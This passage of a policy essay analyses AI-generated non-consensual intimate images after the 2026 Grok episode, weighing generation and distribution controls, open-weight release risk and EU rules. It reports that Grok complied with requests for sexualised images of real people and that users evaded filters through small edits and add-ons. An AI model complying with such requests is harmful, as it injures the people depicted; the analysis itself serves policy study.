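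That estimate is rough and probably too high. Some of the fall may have happened because the craze was fading. People could also still use Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics found that images made there were far more explicit than those on X, and that people could still make sexualised images with Grok on January 20. Nobody seems to have measured how many X users moved there. If people remade half of the blocked images elsewhere, the break-even volume would be only about 1.9.

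The restrictions on X would still have reduced some of the harm, however. Pictures that Grok made on X were public from the start, whereas a picture made in the app reaches other people only if the user shares it. So the restrictions also worked as a distribution control for anyone who moved to the app and kept the result private.

Removal worked less well, even for the most clearly unacceptable images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate identified 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000 Grok images from December 29 to January 8. On January 15, 29% of them were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Images from some deleted posts also remained available through direct links. This is at most a 71% reduction, or a break-even volume of 3.4. The true reduction must be smaller because people could see the images before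 they disappeared.

The generation controls didn't stop the problem either. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations from February 19 to March 27 in which Grok generated an image. It confirmed 1,526 cases, about 3%, in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. In 57 of these, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented.

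This 3% does not show a further fall from 10%, because AI Forensics counted any image of someone in minimal clothing, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. Their data all come from after the restrictions, so they show that the abuse persisted but not whether it was falling. Later evidence is more favourable. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that researchers believed the new filters had reduced undressing images, with a noticeable decline on X. Users of deepfake forums complained about the tighter rules, which suggests the rules had some effect. But Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women.

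Fontana and colleagues' results help explain what the filters missed. Most cases involved small edits to clothing, pose or setting, many of which would look innocent without the photograph and the earlier messages. A filter that checks only the wording of each request will let them through. Checking the whole conversation would catch more, but would probably also block more harmless edits.

Account bans might have helped too. The confirmed cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for 20% of the cases. The 170 users who made more than one such request, including those nine, accounted for 56%. If X had banned those 170 users after their first request, it would have prevented about 45% of the cases, assuming they couldn't open new accounts. That gives a break-even volume of 1.8.

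Keeping a model closed makes strong generation controls possible, but its owner still has to apply them. Grok was not an open-weight model in this episode, and its owner could have added the restrictions before launch. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025, and that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU assessed Grok. The EU's investigation was still undecided in December 2026. A few weeks earlier, Oregon and Virginia had sued SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

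### If an unsafeguarded model is already available

Many people argue that generation controls are pointless once one capable model without safeguards is public, because anyone a careful developer refuses can use that model instead. In the formula, this means m is close to 1, so even a perfect control has a break-even volume of about 1.

Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They reply that extra effort deters many people, even if determined people can still succeed. Their main evidence is an analogy with online piracy. Studies found that legal sales rose by 11% to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated material, although people could still find it elsewhere.

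The analogy supports the general idea but doesn't provide an estimate of m. A rise in legal sales isn't the same as a fall in piracy. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy a legal copy, but someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legitimate substitute, and might search for longer or give up.

Grok provides more direct evidence. Tools for undressing people in photographs had already been available for years, but Grok was making about 6,700 such images an hour, while the other leading sites averaged only 79 combined, according to TechSpot. Most of Grok's images therefore probably didn't come from people switching from those sites. Fontana and colleagues point out that making and spreading such an image used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image and posting it somewhere. Grok reduced this to a single reply. Many people who hadn't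 been willing to go through the four steps were evidently willing to write that reply.

The 85-fold difference overstates the effect of effort. Grok's feature was free and heavily publicized, many of its images were milder than those from a dedicated tool, and counts from other sites miss what people make in private. But even if effort explains only a small part of the difference, m must be well below 1 for casual users.

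It is less clear that a developer's restraint creates this kind of effort. Kamachee and colleagues emphasise that many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill. These teenagers only use apps that other people have built on a model. If an app's operator already has a suitable model, filtering the next one won't affect the teenagers using the app. App stores, search engines and payment processors can make the app harder to find or pay for, and those measures are also generation controls.

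A developer's restraint probably matters most when a new capability first appears. In 2025, for example, apps could already make still images with old open-weight models, but realistic video depended on a few new ones. If the developers of those new models had all filtered them well, app operators would have had to retrain the models or offer worse videos. After one developer releases a capable model without safeguards, restraint by the others achieves much less, though it can still keep the available tools from improving.

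Early choices can also have lasting effects. LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion, came out in March 2022. Its makers didn't publish a version cleaned of CSAM until August 2024, eight months after researchers had found it. By then, developers had used the original to train models that people still use, and cleaning the dataset couldn't change those models.

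For well-funded users, such as the state-backed teams that run influence operations, m is probably close to 1 because they can afford to retrain a model or build their own tools. For casual users, m also depends on whether someone else will make the content for them. On the 4chan board that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, most of the sampled opening posts asked another person to make a deepfake. Those users apparently couldn't or didn't want to make the image themselves, which suggests that effort deters people. But other users fulfilled such requests, so one volunteer with an unsafeguarded model can supply many people who would never have learned to use it.

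## What follows for the release of open-weight models?

A developer considering publishing a video model in December 2026 can't do anything about Alibaba's Wan 2.x, which thousands of people have already downloaded. The developer can affect only the *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing it. The paper's 25 authors include Narayanan and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which have a stake in open release, though these employees wrote in their own names.

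### The marginal-risk framework

An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the technical and legal defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
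5. Judge how easily people could improve the defences in response.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainties.

Distribution controls belong in steps 3 and 5. An email filter that blocks phishing messages does so whether a person or a model wrote them, so an open text model adds less risk than the quality of its phishing emails would suggest. Step 5 covers defences that don't exist yet, including AI-based ones such as better detectors.

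The baseline in step 4 can be the world as it is, or a hypothetical one in which the developer keeps the same model closed. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed version would be safe, and Grok shows why. Using the world as it is also has a drawback, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each increase the harm by 10%, each can call its marginal risk small, yet together they multiply the harm by about 2.6.

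The researchers applied their steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The one on disinformation covered neither existing defences nor evidence of marginal risk. They point out that a study with such gaps is insufficient to show that open models increase the risk, though the gaps don't make it wrong. By the same reasoning, an incomplete study doesn't show that the risk is low.

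They also assessed two cases themselves, judging the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and considerable for NCII. They made the first judgment in February 2024, when they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. By 2026 Rescorla considered AI models very effective at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a judgment about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

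Even a complete analysis wouldn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### A text model that can write political falsehoods

Suppose a company wants to publish a text model that writes political falsehoods about as well as existing open models do. The likely misusers range from a lone partisan to a state-backed team. Both could manage without the new model because people can write falsehoods themselves and thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already available.

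The existing defences are account bans, demotion, limits on resharing and the public's limited interest in falsehoods. Most of the platform controls that researchers have measured could offset less than a threefold rise in volume. This is probably not a worry, because the new model is unlikely to cause a large rise. If existing models already write a post for a tenth of a cent, and distributing it costs one cent, a model that wrote posts for free would let the same budget cover only 10% more of them.

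Platforms could also improve their defences after the release, for instance by limiting how much each account posts or by slowing resharing. Neither measure requires knowing which model wrote a post. A political falsehood does almost no harm unless people see it, so each view that platforms prevent reduces the harm.

The marginal risk of this release therefore looks low, though the evidence about demand behind this estimate comes mostly from wealthy democracies. The risk would look much higher if the model could also run thousands of convincing accounts for months and build followings for them, as Schroeder and colleagues expect AI agents to do, because it would then make distribution easier as well as generation. A developer would learn more from testing for that ability than from checking whether the model will write a false news story.

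A developer that publishes a model's weights instead of releasing the model closed also gives up account monitoring, though a well-funded team could avoid that monitoring anyway by using another open model.

### A video model that can make intimate images

Now suppose the company wants to publish a model that turns one photograph into a realistic video. The people likely to misuse it to make NCII include classmates, former partners and forum volunteers, most of whom have little money or technical skill.

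Kapoor and colleagues analysed the use of image generators to make non-consensual intimate images, and much of their reasoning applies here. People made such images with Photoshop long before AI, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised pictures of women by 2020. Existing defences included StopNCII, which coordinates the removal of known images across platforms. Open models still added considerable risk because people could adapt them to depict a particular person, share the adapted versions with non-experts and easily get around any safeguards.

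The baseline for video is higher in 2026 than it was for still images in 2024. A new model no better than Wan 2.x would add less harm than the first realistic video models did. It would still add some, because casual users respond to small changes in effort. A model that ran on a phone, or needed no add-on to depict a particular person, could bring in people who had never bothered with Wan.

Kapoor and colleagues thought that preventing the spread of general image models was generally not feasible, because many already ran on an iPhone or a MacBook. They considered it feasible and warranted to crack down on models tailored to make NCII, and on the images themselves. But they noted that people can share the images through encrypted or anonymous channels.

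| Step | Text model, political falsehoods | Video model, NCII |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Often well-funded teams who want a mass audience | Mostly individuals with a grudge or a whim |
| Existing risk | High; fluent open models are common | High for still images, newer for video |
| Existing defences | Platform controls and limited demand | Removal after a report, app store rules |
| Marginal risk | Low, unless the model can build audiences | Depends on how much easier it makes abuse |
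| Ease of further defence | Platforms can act on most of the harm | Platforms can't act on harm done unseen |
| Main uncertainty | Demand, and what AI-run accounts can do | How many people would switch to other tools |

The last two rows matter most. Suppose each release raises the number of harmful items by 20%, and platforms respond by cutting the views of each item by 30%. If all the harm comes from views, as it roughly does for political falsehoods, total harm falls to 1.2 × 0.7, or 84% of its old level. If half the harm from an intimate video occurs without an audience, total harm becomes 1.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or 102% of its old level, so the same cut in views doesn't fully offset the increase in items.

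Even the 84% figure makes the text release look better than it is. If the platforms could have cut views without the release, harm would have fallen to 70% of its earlier level, so the release leaves harm a fifth higher than it would have been. The improved defences count as a benefit of the release only if the platforms would not have improved them otherwise.

The two developers also have different options before release. The maker of the video model can leave sexual material out of the training data. There is no known way to filter training data so that a model can't write political falsehoods, because they use the same words as honest news.

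### Permanent weights and temporary defences

A developer who publishes a model because platforms can limit the harm is predicting that they will do so for as long as people use the model. Kapoor and colleagues note that people can still share copies after the developer and the hosting sites stop offering downloads.

Platforms can change their controls at any time, as Facebook did with its emergency measures and its demotion of news. Twitter, the source of much of the evidence on prompts and bans, has changed its owner and its name. If a platform has a 20% chance each year of dropping a given control, that control has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of lasting five years.

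Platforms can also tighten their rules, and laws such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act can force them to. The harm that one release adds may also fade once other developers publish better models. This probably happens quickly for political text, but it happens more slowly for NCII, because a model that makes convincing pictures of a classmate can still do so after a newer one appears.

A developer who withholds a model's weights by mistake loses some months of benefits but can still publish them later, whereas publishing them can't be undone. This is a good argument for releasing in stages but a weak one for never releasing, because the lost benefits accumulate.

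Permanence is sometimes a benefit too. Companies regularly retire closed models, and researchers can then no longer repeat experiments that used them. An open model stays available as long as somebody keeps a copy.

### What people propose

Kapoor and Narayanan favour open release combined with stronger defences across society. Kapoor and colleagues first argue that with a closed model, one company decides for everyone what the model may do, whereas people who have the weights can set their own rules. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' data to anyone. Researchers need weights for many kinds of safety and interpretability work, and safeguards can hinder their research. One team that wanted to simulate how people behave online, including toxic speech, had to use models without filters.

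Openness also helps smaller companies compete. The computing time for Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and others can build on the models without paying that. But Kapoor and colleagues note that some research also needs the training data, and that open models do little about concentration among chip makers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that few studies directly measure the economic value of advanced open models, and that people instead infer it from figures on open-source software and open science.

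AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation, supports banning systems that make sexual deepfakes, but worries about who will be liable. Its *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* calls for safeguards that don't hinder open-source development. According to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, AlgorithmWatch argues that making developers answer for every conceivable misuse by others would harm free research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

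Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations propose tiered release, in which developers open a model only after a rigorous assessment provides credible evidence that they can manage its risks. For a video model, the developer could first filter sexual material out of the training data. Before release, its staff would retrain the model on explicit images to see how much effort it takes to restore what the filter removed. They would then offer the model through a website for some months, watch what people try to do with it, and publish the weights only if the results are acceptable. Z.AI opened GLM-5.3 in stages, but the developers of the video models that Kamachee and colleagues examined reported nothing similar.

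Tests like these cover only what the testers thought to try. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it, and standard evaluations often missed the change. A larger problem is that the conditions are voluntary. In 2025 Meta published its most advanced models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. If one company considers a model too dangerous to open, another can still release a similar one with hardly any evaluation.

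Some researchers would go further and keep models closed above a certain level of capability. Elizabeth Seger and others, whom Kapoor and colleagues cite, argued in 2023 that developers should not publish the weights of some highly capable models, at least at first. Özcan and colleagues would similarly withhold or restrict models at the top of their scale, which pose credible threats. They reason that nobody yet tracks dangerous capabilities well enough to be sure of noticing them before release, and that the absence of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety.

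A threshold makes most sense for harms that grow with general capability and that platforms can't prevent, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. It works badly for NCII, because an image generator small enough to run on a phone would fall below any threshold aimed at the most capable models. The value of the few months that Kapoor and Narayanan think a restriction would gain depends on whether anyone uses them to patch software or prepare other defences.

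Other proposals would put duties on hosting sites and the companies around them. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by AI Forensics in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, though this figure must refer to a larger group than those nine.

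In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) call for due-diligence duties for hosts, app stores, payment providers and domain registrars. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites and found 50 members, 46 of them women, in or associated with deepfake pornography. Of the 50, only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were live at the time. Another 22 had pages that set their biography or portrait beside a link to an AI generation tool. In those cases, a platform has no manipulated image to remove, because the page gives visitors a way to make one.

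Duties on hosts have an advantage over a developer's promise because a host can act after a model is released. A host can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and users who lose one host look for another, as they did after Civitai's ban. But stopping new downloads of a tailored model affects the casual users who are most likely to give up. Kapoor and colleagues also endorse acting against tailored models, so people who disagree about open release can agree on this.

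### American and European rules

American policy has moved from studying open weights to encouraging them. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to report on their risks and benefits. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024 and recommended monitoring the risks without restricting open weights for the time being. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open release. Özcan and colleagues surveyed the rules that month and found voluntary guidelines but no enforceable federal framework specifically for developing or releasing open-weight models.

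The European Union's AI Act covers open models but exempts some of them from certain duties. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a developer qualifies for the exemption by using a free and open-source licence, charging nothing, and publishing the weights, the architecture and information on use. Models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk can't qualify, so their developers may still publish the weights but must meet all the duties.

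Until recently, these rules did little about NCII. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act treats NCII and CSAM as relevant risks for models with systemic risk. But Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* objects that the code lets developers decide whether to assess and reduce these risks. These provisions did not cover image generators below the systemic-risk level.

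The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) closed much of that gap. Since December 2, 2026, it has prohibited companies from placing on the EU market any AI system that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It prohibits systems that make CSAM as well. The ban applies to providers in two situations:

- The provider intends the system to make such material.
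- The system foreseeably and reproducibly makes it "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this and to correct known misuse.

The second situation extends the ban beyond "nudify" apps to general image and video generators. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises providers of such models to prioritize filtering their training data, along with checking inputs and outputs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

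The ban's reach over open-weight models is less clear. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, points out that the Act's usual open-source exemption doesn't apply to prohibited practices, so an open licence is no defence. But the ban covers AI *systems*, which the Act distinguishes from models, and the European Commission's help desk for the Act treats an interface as a component of a system. A developer that uploads only a file of weights could therefore argue that it has released a model, not a system. Alexandersson thinks it isn't obvious that sharing weights falls under the ban.

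The regulation's preamble is some evidence against that argument. It says the corrective steps a provider must take depend on how the provider released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. Legislators would have had little reason to write this if open releases were exempt. But in October 2026 Shultz and colleagues asked for the rules to cover misuse of open-weight models, which suggests they didn't think the text clearly covered it.

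If the ban does apply, whether a developer has breached it depends largely on what counts as a significant technical modification. A video model might produce no nudity as published but produce it readily once a user loads an add-on from a hosting site. Training that add-on takes some skill, while loading it may take a few clicks. The original developer has probably not breached the ban if a court treats the training as the modification, but may have if the court looks at the loading instead.

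Whoever made the add-on is responsible for the add-on itself. Köver reports that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result, which counts as a new system. Alexandersson goes further and calls it illegal to upload an add-on designed to undress people. That is plausible given the maker's purpose, but an add-on is also just a file of weights, so the question about models and systems applies here too.

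The preamble lists safeguards that providers could use, including data cleaning, refusal training, output filters, usage restrictions and detection of abuse. Only data cleaning and refusal training are built into the weights, so a developer who publishes weights has fewer ways to comply than one who runs a website. The law makes compliance easier by requiring only corrections that are reasonable for the kind of release, so developers have a lighter duty to correct misuse if they give up the power to do so.

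Private use is another weak point. The regulation prohibits a deployer from using a system to make this material, and Alexandersson takes this to include someone at a home computer. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, and the 2026 amendment didn't change that definition. National criminal law will probably govern such cases in practice, as Alexandersson also expects.

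The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until January 8, 2027. In the Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, says that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep "nudify" apps off their services. It is thus treating app stores and search engines as places to restrict the tools, separately from any duty to remove the pictures.

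### Models from several countries

Developers of leading open models work under different governments. Meta and OpenAI are American, Mistral is French, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI are Chinese. Özcan and colleagues found that China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open models but focus on issues such as content control and intellectual property. As of July 2025, Britain had no specific rules for advanced open-weight models, and governments had not agreed on a common standard.

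The AI Act applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. This gives regulators some leverage over a company like Alibaba, which does business in Europe and would be hurt by a fine based on its turnover. Because so much of the explicit video on Civitai came from Alibaba's Wan 2.x models, the company's decision about its training data could matter more than rules for many small developers.

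An anonymous developer with no European business has much less to fear, and Alexandersson expects some users to turn to less restricted models from such developers. Websites are also hard to control. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest "nudify" sites were still online the day the ban took effect, and that people could reach most of the biggest ones from at least two EU countries. One day is too soon to judge enforcement, which falls largely to national authorities. The German authority has more than 40 new posts for all its work under the AI Act.
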